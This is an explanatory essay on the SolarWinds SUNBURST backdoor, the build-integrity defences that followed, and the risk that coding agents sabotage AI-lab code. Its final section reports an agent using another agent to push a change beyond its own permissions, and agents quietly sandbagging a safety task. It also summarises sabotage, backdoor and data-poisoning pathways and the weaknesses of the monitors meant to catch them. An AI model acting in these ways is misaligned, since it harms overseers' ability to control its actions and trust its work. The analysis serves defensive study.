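At least three organisations had trouble with an Orion server before FireEye identified the cause. The earliest known case was at the US Department of Justice, which was trying out Orion in May 2020. According to Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’*, which summarises Kim Zetter's 2023 reporting in *Wired*, the department noticed suspicious traffic that month, although it had said it did not know about the hack until 24 December. The headline goes too far, because the department apparently did not know what the traffic meant. Its statement about December may therefore have been true, if incomplete.

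Most of the public detail comes from the SEC's amended complaint. The SEC identifies the customer only as a government agency but quotes testimony that calls it "DOJ". The agency told SolarWinds in June 2020 that Orion was contacting a website for no known reason. SolarWinds traced the traffic to one component of Orion and found that it was trying to send out information about the network it was on. Six months later, FireEye found the SUNBURST backdoor in the same component. The traffic from June matches the backdoor's first message to its coordinator.

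SolarWinds had therefore found the right part of its product but misjudged the cause. Timothy Brown, the company's head of information security, thought that either an attacker was already in the customer's network or attackers were studying Orion for use in larger attacks. According to the SEC, he did not consider that SolarWinds might have shipped the malicious code itself.

SUNBURST's imitation of Orion's own traffic encouraged this mistake. Brown testified that the traffic looked like the work of extra software on the customer's machine that was targeting SolarWinds. The company looked for weaknesses that such an attacker might use and found "numerous" ones, some of them years old. By September, an engineering manager was asking Brown and others to accept the risk of old flaws in Orion because his teams could not keep up with the new reports. Investigators who expect an accidental flaw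 and find several have less reason to suspect a deliberate one, and code written by an AI agent could present the same difficulty. Reviewing Orion's source code would not have helped SolarWinds either, because SUNSPOT had left the repository clean.

Some employees worried that the problem was wider. In an internal chat on 18 June, one wrote that part of his biggest concern was that "there are other cases like this but unnoticed", and a security colleague agreed.

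Mandiant and Microsoft were investigating as well as SolarWinds. According to Cybersecurity Help, a security news site that also summarised Zetter's reporting, both came across the compromise at that time without realising its significance. Mandiant then belonged to FireEye, so FireEye had seen part of the campaign about six months before exposing it in December.

The intruders may have known about the inquiry and withdrawn because of it. The SEC alleged that they were reading email from SolarWinds' security staff during this period, and they removed SUNBURST from the build environment in June, the month the Justice Department contacted the company about Orion. No public evidence confirms that they knew, and they may have withdrawn because they already had enough targets.

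### The think tank and the security company

Volexity, a US firm that investigates computer break-ins, found the same intruders at a think tank they had already entered twice. Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* reports that they stayed hidden for years during the first break-in and were mainly after the email of particular people. The third time, in June and July 2020, they came in through Orion.

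SecurityWeek, a security news site, reported that Volexity suspected the think tank's SolarWinds server at the time but did not know how the intruders had used it. They might, for example, have found an unknown flaw in the product. Volexity said in a fuller statement, quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (2020), that it was therefore "not in a position to report the circumstances surrounding the breach to SolarWinds".

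Investigators have good reason not to accuse a supplier on a hunch, but SolarWinds was then trying to explain a similar problem at the Justice Department. It would have learned from even an incomplete report that a second, unrelated customer had trouble with an Orion server. Volexity also called the intruders by its own name, Dark Halo, and published their connection to SolarWinds only after FireEye had described the backdoor.

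In October 2020, another customer told SolarWinds that Orion had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. The SEC's complaint doesn't name the customer, but a later court ruling in the case identified it as Palo Alto Networks, the security company that owns Unit 42. After FireEye's disclosure, Palo Alto Networks said that its software had blocked the attack and that the company had thought the incident was isolated.

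SolarWinds had better reason to suspect that the two reports were connected, because both involved the same component of Orion. According to the SEC, more than a dozen employees took part in a group chat on 5 November, and several pointed out the resemblance to the Justice Department case. A security employee wrote that he would prefer nobody to mention the earlier case to the customer, and a manager agreed. On a call that day, the customer asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave like this before. The security employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied."

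SolarWinds staff told the customer that the likely cause was a known weakness for which the customer had not installed the fix. The customer replied that an unknown weakness seemed more likely and urged SolarWinds to treat the incident as an outside attack, but SolarWinds still did not find the cause.

The company's procedure for grading incidents also kept the two reports separate. Staff graded incidents from 0 to 3 and had to tell the chief executive about any graded 2 or higher. An incident could meet that threshold if it affected several customers or if other customers were vulnerable to it. SolarWinds graded both reports 0. The SEC alleged that the company treated the October report as a single customer's problem, even though employees had linked it to the earlier report, and that Brown did not tell the chief executive about either.

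These details come from one side of a lawsuit, though many are quoted from the company's own messages. In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including those about how SolarWinds had graded and disclosed the two incidents. His decision concerned the company's duties to investors, not whether its engineers should have found the backdoor.

In January 2021, SolarWinds acknowledged two customer support incidents, almost certainly the Justice Department and Palo Alto Networks cases. The company said it had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, which fits the Justice Department, Mandiant and Microsoft. It dated the second to November, the month of the call with Palo Alto Networks. SolarWinds said it had failed to identify SUNBURST in both cases.

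### What the official reviews found

HSToday, a homeland security news site, noted that a private company found the campaign and reported it to CISA, even though the US government had its own intrusion detection tools. EINSTEIN, CISA's main tool for monitoring civilian agencies' traffic, worked largely by recognising already identified threats. Nobody had yet identified SUNBURST, and the servers it contacted were new.

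The intruders also ran the operation partly from servers inside the United States. SolarWinds said these were outside the monitoring authority of US intelligence, which mainly watches foreign networks. In February 2021, Neuberger, of the White House, said that the intelligence agencies could see little of private networks, and that launching the attack from within the country had made it even harder for the government to see.

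GAO's 2022 review drew on interviews with officials and the agencies' own reports of what went wrong. Agencies told GAO that sharing information with one another was often difficult and slow. They also found that they could collect only limited evidence because some had preserved much less data than others.

Much of that data consists of logs, the records that computers keep of events such as sign-ins and connections. Logs matter especially when an intruder has been present for months. FireEye could trace its intruders back to the Orion server because it still had evidence from the start of the intrusion. An agency that had deleted its logs from the spring of 2020 might have found the same intruders in December and never learned how they got in.

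GAO's findings mostly concern the response after FireEye's disclosure, when agencies already knew what to look for, so they are only indirect evidence about the delay before the disclosure. Agencies that struggled to share information during a declared emergency probably did not share faint suspicions more easily in the preceding summer, but GAO did not show that better sharing would have exposed the backdoor sooner.

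The agencies were slow to fix the problems. In June 2021, CISA was still helping some of them remove the intruders, according to passages from GAO's report quoted by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). In December 2023, GAO found that some agencies still did not meet federal logging requirements.

The Senate intelligence committee discussed information sharing in February 2021. Its chairman, Mark Warner, said the country might still have been unaware of the compromise if FireEye had not come forward. Brad Smith of Microsoft asked Congress to require companies to report serious attacks, and Kevin Mandia of FireEye wanted them to be able to do so confidentially. Such a rule would have required the disclosure that FireEye made voluntarily. It might have helped less with the warnings of the previous summer, because a company can only report an attack it recognises, and Volexity had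 held back because it could not say what had happened.

### Skill or scattered evidence?

SolarWinds has always stressed the attackers' skill, calling the operation one of the most complex and sophisticated in history. The company benefits from that explanation, since few people would blame a software maker for losing to an exceptional opponent. Still, a lot of evidence supports it, including the clean repository and the later tools that the intruders varied for each victim.

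The attackers' skill explains less of the delay in the months before the backdoor existed. In August 2018, the SolarWinds engineer who had warned about remote access told managers that someone using a device the company did not control could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleged that the intruders later got in from such a device and copied data without triggering software meant to detect this. If so, part of the delay came from a gap in monitoring that a much less skilled attacker could also have exploited.

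Despite the attackers' skill, the Justice Department, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks all noticed trouble with Orion servers between May and October 2020, while the backdoor was at work. But it was disguised well enough that they and SolarWinds were each left with a more ordinary explanation.

The other common explanation, that the defenders failed to pool what they knew, can account for only the later part of the delay. No outsider is known to have noticed anything before May 2020. By then more than half of the 466 days had passed, as had about two-thirds of the longer period that starts in January 2019.

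From the summer onwards, though, the explanation is strong. By the end of July, investigators had looked into suspicious Orion servers at a government department and at a think tank. The two victims had little else in common, so anyone who knew about both cases would have had reason to ask whether Orion was at fault. If someone had then taken the software apart in early August, the public would have learned of the backdoor about four months sooner.

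It is far from certain that pooling the evidence would have exposed the backdoor sooner. In the Justice Department case, four organisations shared their evidence, including two of the most capable investigators in the industry, and they did not find it. By November, SolarWinds' own staff had connected two of the reports, but they did not find it either, even though they had the source code and more evidence than any single customer.

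The earlier investigators apparently did not check the finished Orion file for malicious code. FireEye did so in December without access to the source code, although its subsidiary Mandiant had missed the backdoor in the Justice Department case. Sharing evidence would have given investigators a better reason to examine the file, but one of them would still have had to suspect software that carried a valid SolarWinds signature.

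## Which defences followed, and what can they prove about code?

FireEye found SUNBURST because its investigators grew suspicious enough to examine the code inside a signed file. The main technical defences that gained attention after the attack routinely check where a finished program came from, or whether it matches its source code, so they do not depend on anyone becoming suspicious. SolarWinds redesigned its build system around such checks, and the US government wrote rules for its software suppliers.

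Two cases help show what these defences can prove. In a tampered build case, the source code in the repository is clean but the build machine alters it, as happened at SolarWinds. In a harmful source case, someone with permission to change the code submits a harmful change, and the build machine compiles it correctly. A coding agent that sabotaged code through its ordinary work would be submitting harmful source.

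### Reproducible builds

A reproducible build gives an identical file whenever anyone compiles the same source. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, add that everyone must first agree on the exact versions of the source and of all the other software the build depends on.

Suppose a company has two build machines, run by different staff. Both fetch version 5 of a small invoicing program, compile it with the same compiler and calculate the hash of the result, which serves as the file's fingerprint. The two hashes normally agree. Then an intruder on machine A adds some hidden lines during the build:

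| Machine | What the compiler reads | Hash of the finished program |
|---|---|---|
| A | Version 5 plus the hidden lines | 91c7… |
| B | Version 5 | 4f2a… |

The company can see that something is wrong without reading any compiled code or knowing what a backdoor looks like. A third machine would help it work out which one is at fault. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe a larger version of this check, in which many semi-trusted builders publish their hashes and users trust the hash that more than half of them report.

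Building Orion a second time on a machine the intruders did not control, and comparing the hashes of the two builds, would very probably have exposed the tampering. It might have done so as early as October 2019, because the intruders' harmless test code would have changed the hash just as a backdoor would. The comparison would not detect harmful code already in the source, because both machines would compile it in the same way and the hashes would match.

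The practical difficulty is that untampered builds often differ too. Lamb and Zacchiroli found that the biggest cause is the date and time, which many tools write into the finished file. Other causes include the name of the build folder and the order in which the computer happened to list the source files. Developers have to remove these differences one by one.

Debian, a free operating system, tests whether its packages are reproducible by building each one twice under conditions that differ as much as possible, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead. In 2021, after seven years of work, more than 95% of the roughly 30,000 packages in its development version were reproducible.

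### SolarWinds' redesign

Anyone can rebuild Debian's packages because their source code is public, but Orion's source code is private. According to SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for supply-chain security, the owner of private code must either show it to several outside builders or run several independent build systems itself, which the guidelines call "likely prohibitively expensive".

SolarWinds chose it anyway, and SolarWinds announced the new system in June 2022. SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, a 2023 description, sets out three separate environments:

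1. The standard environment builds the software from instructions in the repository, and signs and logs each step.
2. The validation environment, which has no internet connection, repeats the same build.
3. The security environment scans and checks the product before release.

SolarWinds compares builds from separate environments before it releases anything, though its descriptions of which environments it compares vary. Lee McClendon, its head of research and development, said in a webcast covered by Cybersecurity Dive that if the builds don't all match, there was a problem somewhere that needs investigating.

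The system also creates each build machine for a single task and then destroys it, according to SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*. SUNSPOT had waited on a build server for the next build to start, which is much harder on a machine that exists for only one task. No employee has access to all three environments.

Caleb Queern of the consultancy KPMG said on the same webcast that an attacker would now need "double the effort". That depends on how separate the environments are. If one administrator's password opens two of them, breaking into the second takes almost no extra effort. If they share no passwords, staff or weaknesses, the attacker has to break in twice and make exactly the same change in both places.

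The comparison covers the software's components but not the Microsoft installer that contains them, a type of file SolarWinds says it cannot build identically twice. It would still have caught SUNBURST, which was in one of Orion's components. However, customers cannot repeat the comparison themselves, and these accounts of how well the system works come from SolarWinds.

If a SolarWinds programmer submitted harmful source code, the build environments would all build it and the results would match. To catch such code, SolarWinds requires colleagues to review code before it joins the repository and uses automated tools to scan it for known kinds of flaw.

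### Signed records of how software was built

Provenance is a verifiable record of where software came from and how its makers built it. Customers can check, themselves or with a program, that the record matches what they expect, for example that the file came from the official repository and build system.

One tool for this, in-toto, predates the SolarWinds attack. The *in-toto Joint Security Assessment* (2019) from CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source projects, lists what the tool controls: which steps the supplier must carry out, who may carry out each one, and how the output of one step feeds the next. If the rules allow only the build team to compile the program, a file compiled by anyone else should fail the check.

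SLSA recommends in-toto's format for the records and specifies what they must contain. Its guidelines for builds have three levels above zero:

| Level | Main requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the supplier built the package | Against mistakes, though anyone can easily forge the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build |
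| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Against tampering during the build |

SLSA's lower two levels would have done little against SUNSPOT, because the record could have correctly named SolarWinds' own repository and build server, and the intruders tampered with nothing after the build. According to SLSA's guidelines, which list SolarWinds as an example of an attack on the build process, the higher levels make it harder for an intruder to forge records or stay on the build platform.

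Even Build 3 assumes that the platform's administrators are honest and that nobody has stolen their accounts. SLSA tells customers to accept a platform's records only if they trust its controls on administrators. That condition would have mattered at SolarWinds, where, the SEC alleged, the intruders used several administrator accounts. Comparing independent builds gives stronger evidence in such a case, because it can expose a build platform that has produced a false record.

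If the source code contained a harmful change, the record would be accurate and look normal, but it could later show investigators which releases included the change.

### Wheeler's reply to Thompson

Rebuilding on a clean machine fails against the backdoor that Ken Thompson described, because the compiler carries it to the new machine. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) develops and tests a defence that the programmer Henry Spencer proposed in a short post in 1998. The defence requires a second compiler, unrelated to the suspect one, that can compile the suspect compiler's source code.

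In the simplest case, the suspect compiler's makers built it with an earlier copy compiled from the same source. The test then works like this:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler, the first copy.
2. Use the first copy to compile the same source code again. This produces the second copy.
3. Compare the second copy with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

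The first copy will not match the suspect compiler, because two unrelated compilers translate the same source code into different instructions. But it should behave the same way, since it comes from the same source. When it compiles that source, it should therefore produce a second copy identical to the file an untampered version of the suspect compiler would have produced. If the suspect compiler contains a backdoor that its source code lacks, the second copy will not contain the backdoor and will differ from the suspect compiler.

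Wheeler's test requires only limited trust in the unrelated compiler, which can be slow and can even contain its own backdoors, as long as they do not affect the test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in a coordinated way or interfere with the test itself.

Wheeler proved that the method works if certain assumptions hold, and tried it on four compilers, including one that contained a deliberate backdoor. The largest was GCC, a widely used compiler. At first the files did not match. Wheeler eventually found that GCC's build process had copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. With that corrected, the files were identical. A mismatch can therefore have an innocent cause that takes an expert a long time to find.

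SolarWinds would not have needed this method, because its compiler had not been tampered with. The method also does not help against malicious source code. Wheeler states that it can show only that a program corresponds to its source, so someone must still review the source.

### What remains for harmful source

Suppose a programmer who maintains a login system weakens the check on who may sign in. Independent machines build the program identically, the provenance record is correct, and nobody has tampered with the compiler. This evidence shows that the customer received the code in the repository, but not whether that code should have been there.

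Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025) began to cover the earlier part of the process by adding a Source Track, a set of levels for how organisations write, review and manage source code. The track calls for reliable records of who changed what, and for technical controls that stop people from skipping required checks. At the highest level, a reviewer's approval lapses if the author changes the code afterwards.

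Such rules can show that a review took place, but not that it was any good. SLSA's list of threats includes a reviewer who approves harmful code because it looks harmless, and one who approves changes without reading them. The list states that SLSA does not currently address either threat. Both could arise with a coding agent, particularly one that submits more code than its reviewers have time to read.

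Testing can catch harmful source code if the tests happen to trigger the harmful behaviour. A test that tries to sign in with a wrong password might expose a weakened login check. Testing would miss a change that takes effect only in circumstances the testers had not thought of.

Limits on access reduce the damage even when nobody recognises the code as harmful. Under SolarWinds' rule for its new system, developers control what they build but have "zero control over how those things are validated and secured". A developer who slips harmful code past a reviewer therefore cannot also switch off the scans. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to let it edit a product's code but not the build system or the tests used to check its work.

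Build checks also make source review more useful. Once a rebuild has shown that the program matches its source, a careful review of the source is evidence about the program as well.

### How far the defences have spread

In early 2021 David Wheeler, director of open source supply chain security at the Linux Foundation, wrote that "almost all software today is not reproducible", according to Cybersecurity Dive. He expected companies with private code to take longer than open-source projects to change this.

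The best recent measurements come from Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. They tried to rebuild 34,005 packages of reusable code from four large public collections, using only publicly available information. Developers build the packages in these collections themselves and upload the results. Only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had signed provenance.

For packages without provenance, the results were as follows. The last column multiplies the other two.

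| Collection | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | All attempts that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures are generous because Solarin and colleagues counted files as matching if they differed only in content that does not run, such as documentation. They also left out packages with no link to public source code.

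Packages with provenance matched more often when rebuilt, but mostly because their developers had better build practices in general. Rebuilding the same packages with the recorded provenance, rather than without it, raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in RubyGems the share fell slightly.

Between 13% and 47% of completed rebuilds did not match, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect tampering by rebuilding. In the cases that Solarin and colleagues examined closely, the common causes were mundane, such as a slightly different version of a build tool. A security team that saw so many false alarms would soon stop investigating them and could miss a real case of tampering. Debian's much higher match rate matters because a mismatch is worth investigating only where mismatches are rare.

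*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducibility doesn't benefit users until independent verifiers rebuild the software and compare the builds, and installation tools act on the results. It finds very few such verifiers. A company that controls its whole build process can move faster. Red Hat's *Zero CVEs* reports that the software company built more than two million files to SLSA's Build 3 level in 2025 and has since made its builds fully reproducible, though Red Hat is describing its own product.

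There is less evidence that the defences stop attacks than that they have been adopted. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *In-Toto*, tested their tool against 30 past supply-chain compromises, and according to SLSA's guidelines, the SLSA framework could have prevented many well-known attacks. In both cases, the people who designed the defence judged it after the attacks had happened. Attacks that a defence deterred are also hard to count.

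### From a presidential order to an optional form

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, five months after FireEye's disclosure. It directed NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance on secure software development, and OMB, the White House budget office, to make federal agencies follow it. Several of its requirements responded directly to the SolarWinds attack, including that suppliers keep their build environments separate and maintain accurate data on the origin of their code.

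OMB put this into practice in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, which let agencies use certain outside software only if the supplier attested that it followed the NIST guidance. CISA wrote a standard attestation form, the "Common Form" described in Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The process took effect across the government in 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

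OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) ended the requirement on 23 January 2026 by rescinding M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. Each agency must still keep a complete inventory of its software and hardware, and must now set its own security policies based on its risks. Agencies may still use the form, and may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

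OMB objected mainly that the old rules had become paperwork. Its memorandum calls them "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also says the rules neglected insecure hardware and diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs.

A signed form records a supplier's statement about its general practices, so a customer cannot use it to check a particular file. A supplier could complete the form in good faith while intruders were altering its builds. Matching hashes from independent machines are much better evidence because they concern the file itself and do not depend on the supplier's word.

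Defenders of the old rules can reply that with a common form, every supplier at least knew what the government expected. Morrison Foerster's lawyers predicted that the new "ad hoc approach" would create more uncertainty for government suppliers. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts*, an opinion piece, calls it odd that OMB still endorsed the resources created under the rules it had repealed. OMB evidently objected more to making the form compulsory than to its contents. In its memorandum, OMB calls the old process unproven but offers no evidence that separate policies at each agency will work better.

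The federal rules seem to have had little influence on SolarWinds' redesign of its build system. The company announced the new system three months before M-22-18 appeared, and said it was a response to the SUNBURST attack. It later compared the system with the federal guidance and concluded that the system already met nearly all of it. But SolarWinds had just been through one of the best-known attacks in history, and suppliers without that experience had less reason to change unless a customer required it.

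### How the SEC's case ended

The SEC's case against SolarWinds also depended on what the company had said about its own security. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the fraud claims that survived the judge's 2024 ruling concerned the company's Security Statement, a published description of its security practices. The SEC alleged that the statement was misleading and that Brown, the company's security head, had promoted it.

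The two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November they instead asked to end the case. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs, and SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claims against the SEC over the case.

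The SEC said the dismissal was "in the exercise of its discretion" and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. It did not explain what had changed since July. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, so the dismissal neither confirms the SEC's allegations nor clears the company. But the 2024 ruling had allowed a fraud claim over a supplier's public description of its security to go forward, which gives other suppliers a reason to be careful about what they publish.

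## What could a coding agent sabotage inside an AI laboratory?

Build checks cannot catch harmful source code, so the danger from a coding agent depends on how much code it submits, where that code runs and who reads it first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported in August 2026 that Claude writes a large majority of the code added to its production codebases, according to a news story carried by the investment platform Webull.

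Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts the share at more than 80% in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The total amount of code has grown too, with the typical engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. It is a better guide to the reviewers' workload, since every extra line needs checking, useful or not.

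An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon said in January 2026 that he no longer writes any code himself (Fortune, 2026). This is one person's account and does not show how much of OpenAI's code its agents write.

### Which code an agent can reach

In February 2026, Anthropic was using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in research, model training, security and the safeguards on its released models. Some of this work had no human operator, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). A laboratory's work in these areas involves several kinds of code:

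- Training code turns data into a new model. It includes the programs that produce and filter the data.
- Evaluation code tests what a model can do and how it behaves.
- Monitoring code searches records of what AI agents have done for signs of harmful behaviour.
- Access controls determine which people and programs can reach sensitive material, such as a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
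- Research experiments test ideas, sometimes with programs that a researcher writes for a single study.

Customers tend to complain about faults in a product they use, but a fault in evaluation or monitoring code may produce reassuring results that give nobody a reason to look for it.

Anthropic limits what its agents can do. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that followed Opus 4.6, had no permission to manage access controls. But the model still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company, and Anthropic concluded that it could not dismiss any of its main concerns because of limited access alone.

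An agent may also exceed its own permissions by acting through other agents. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that could not deploy code and asked another agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human reviewer stopped the change. Clinton concluded that limits on an agent must account for the other agents it can contact.

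Some of the most capable models may work only inside the laboratory. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model that appears more powerful than its best released one and does not plan to release it. In February, Anthropic had counted among its safeguards outside researchers who study Claude and users who report strange behaviour, but neither group can examine a model kept inside the company or warn of problems with it.

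### Who reads the code first

In February and April 2026, Anthropic described checks on changes to its shared codebases. A person reviewed the code before it was merged. A Claude model also checked it for common errors, obvious security weaknesses and any mismatch between the change's stated purpose and its actual effects. In February, the model could comment on a change but not block it.

The remaining check was a set of automatic tests of security rules, called invariant tests. For example, if two machines must not exchange network traffic, a test confirms that they can't. These tests work whether a violation is accidental or deliberate, and nobody has to recognise the code as harmful. They can protect only the rules that someone has thought to write down.

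These checks covered most of the code that Anthropic used directly to develop models or run its infrastructure, but only some of its research code. Anthropic noted that staff merge research code into the main codebase less consistently, so the AI reviewer is mainly relevant to infrastructure. This gap is significant because even a short research program that is never merged can influence safety decisions if it produces a false result and colleagues believe it.

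Clinton describes a newer arrangement in which people read less of the code. Anthropic now divides its codebase by risk and reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some entire codebases still require strict human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes. Several AI reviewers examine each change, each looking for a narrow kind of problem. The system records the reasons for every approval, and people later check a sample that favours riskier changes. People may therefore read code outside the critical areas only after it has been merged, or may never read it.

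Clinton defends the change by arguing that human review was never perfect and that people could not keep up with the volume. He adds that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. This is useful evidence about ordinary mistakes but weaker evidence about sabotage, because an author who wants to hide a flaw can make it look harmless. Anthropic's security team also tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them, which is a much more direct test of whether they can detect sabotage, but Clinton gives no results.

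One worry is that Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. Clinton argues that separate reviewers with narrow tasks do not share blind spots and can catch each other's mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes caused by missing information or divided attention, but less clear for weaknesses that come from the models' shared training. In February, Anthropic reported several small tests of whether a model monitoring another copy of itself would overlook bad behaviour. It saw nothing concerning, although it relied largely on another Claude model to grade the results.

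Clinton's list of threats also leaves out agents that cause harm because of their own misalignment. It covers agents that someone has compromised or misled, outside software that an agent trusts but someone has tampered with, and ordinary security flaws. Clinton does say that the company treats its agents as a new type of insider threat, and Anthropic deals with misaligned agents more directly in its risk reports.

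### How the risk reports divide the danger

In February, Anthropic defined sabotage as a model using its access to exploit, manipulate or tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. That definition covered harm the model caused inadvertently. The April update excluded "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people, which brought the definition closer to the ordinary meaning of "sabotage".

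The reports describe risk pathways, or routes from a model's misaligned actions to serious harm. None of the pathways is a catastrophe in itself. For example, a backdoor in a laboratory's code might not injure anyone but could make it easier for a later model to escape control. Anthropic prioritizes actions that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a large proportion, such as 50% or more.

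Four of the eight pathways in the February report concern a laboratory's own code, data and research. The other four are a model copying its weights to an outside server, a model running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, sabotage at other AI developers, and manipulation of government decisions.

For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to take misaligned actions (frequency) and how hard the most difficult one would be (complexity). It then listed the factors that make harm less likely and rated each as weak, moderate or strong. The table gives the February ratings for the four pathways. "Lack of inclination" means the model is unlikely to attempt the sabotage.

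| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and review | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak | Limited dependence on AI: weak; training on similar tasks: weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | None |
| Code backdoors that help later models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security: moderate |
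| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Better defences in future: weak |

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 for harmful aims and found no sign of a consistent one. This is most reassuring about pathways that need many harmful actions, because a model would have to pursue the same aim in many settings and the tests would probably have revealed it. A few harmful actions are harder to rule out, because they could result from misalignment that appears only in circumstances the tests did not reproduce. Lack of inclination therefore provides only moderate reassurance about backdoors and targeted sabotage.

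### Many small failures or a few large ones

Diffuse underperformance means a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, a little at a time and in many places. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Anthropic's examples include buggy or needlessly slow code, made-up data, and time spent on unpromising ideas. Each act is simple, which explains the low complexity rating, but the model would need many of them to hold back a whole research field. It would also have to keep its safety work from looking noticeably worse than its other work.

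This pathway is hard to detect because each act can look like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic considered monitoring only a weak defence because a model might underperform without mentioning it in its written reasoning. It also doubted that comparing Claude's performance across research areas would reveal the problem, because the areas differ so much in difficulty.

Anthropic took some comfort from people still taking part in all the critical research work. It estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard. But a safeguard that should take three weeks could then take twelve, and by that time the laboratory might have released the model that the safeguard was meant to protect against. Anthropic rated human involvement as a weak factor and expected it to weaken further as more research became automated.

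Its other weak factor was training. Anthropic trains its models to do well on a wide range of coding and machine-learning tasks, which discourages sandbagging on those tasks and probably on similar safety work, but it did not train them directly on safety research.

According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, Anthropic argued in its August report that moderate delays would do no critical harm, severe delays would be obvious at the level of a whole project, and researchers remained sceptical of the models' work. The post objects that scepticism helps only if people look at the work itself, and that staff tend to watch summaries and scores instead as the pace increases. Anthropic's own experience supports the objection, since several of its agents quietly held back on a safety research task and nobody noticed for three days because the automated scores still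 looked normal.

Another critic, thezvi, agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, that people would probably notice conscious sandbagging in time, but doubts that they would notice a model that simply lacks motivation for the work. thezvi thinks some of this unmotivated underperformance already exists, though probably not enough to be a serious problem by itself. Underperformance harms research in the same way whether or not the model intends it.

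Targeted sabotage consists of a few well-chosen actions. A model might put a damaging bug into an important system, or tamper with a few experiments so that they give the opposite result. Anyone who saw such an action would recognise it as wrong, but these actions might be so rare that no one notices them.

Anthropic rated the complexity high because the model would have to find an important, poorly monitored opportunity and exploit it well. The company tries not to rely heavily on any one experiment, and it checks findings in more ways as it relies on them more, so one false result would usually do limited damage. Much of the harm would also be reversible if staff found it quickly, and finding one act of sabotage would lead them to look for others.

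Anthropic expected monitoring to work better for code than for other parts of research, such as suggesting a hypothesis or interpreting a result. A reviewer can compare code with its stated purpose, but bad advice about which experiment to run next may contain no clear error.

### Backdoors for later models

In the pathway closest to SolarWinds, a model inserts a backdoor that a later model could find and use. The backdoor would make the laboratory's systems easier to compromise and so enable the other kinds of sabotage. The model might also give engineers an innocent explanation for any suspicious-looking code.

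The frequency rating is low because a few backdoors in important places could be enough. Code also stays in use after the agent that wrote it has finished, so the agent does not have to act again. At SolarWinds, three infected builds reached thousands of customers.

The complexity rating is high because the backdoor would have to meet several conflicting conditions. It would have to help a later model much more than existing accidental flaws could, and be hard for the laboratory's staff to notice but easy for the later model to find. A far more capable model might find it easily, but could probably compromise the systems without much help, so the backdoor would add little. Anthropic concluded that success would probably require considerable strategic thinking, many attempts, or both. Many attempts would give reviewers more chances to find a backdoor.

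Review is somewhat stronger here than in early research because Anthropic reviews security-relevant code much more consistently. But Anthropic's moderate rating for monitoring relied partly on the model's limited ability to be subtle. In April, the company wrote that Mythos Preview still struggled with subtlety, "though less than previous models".

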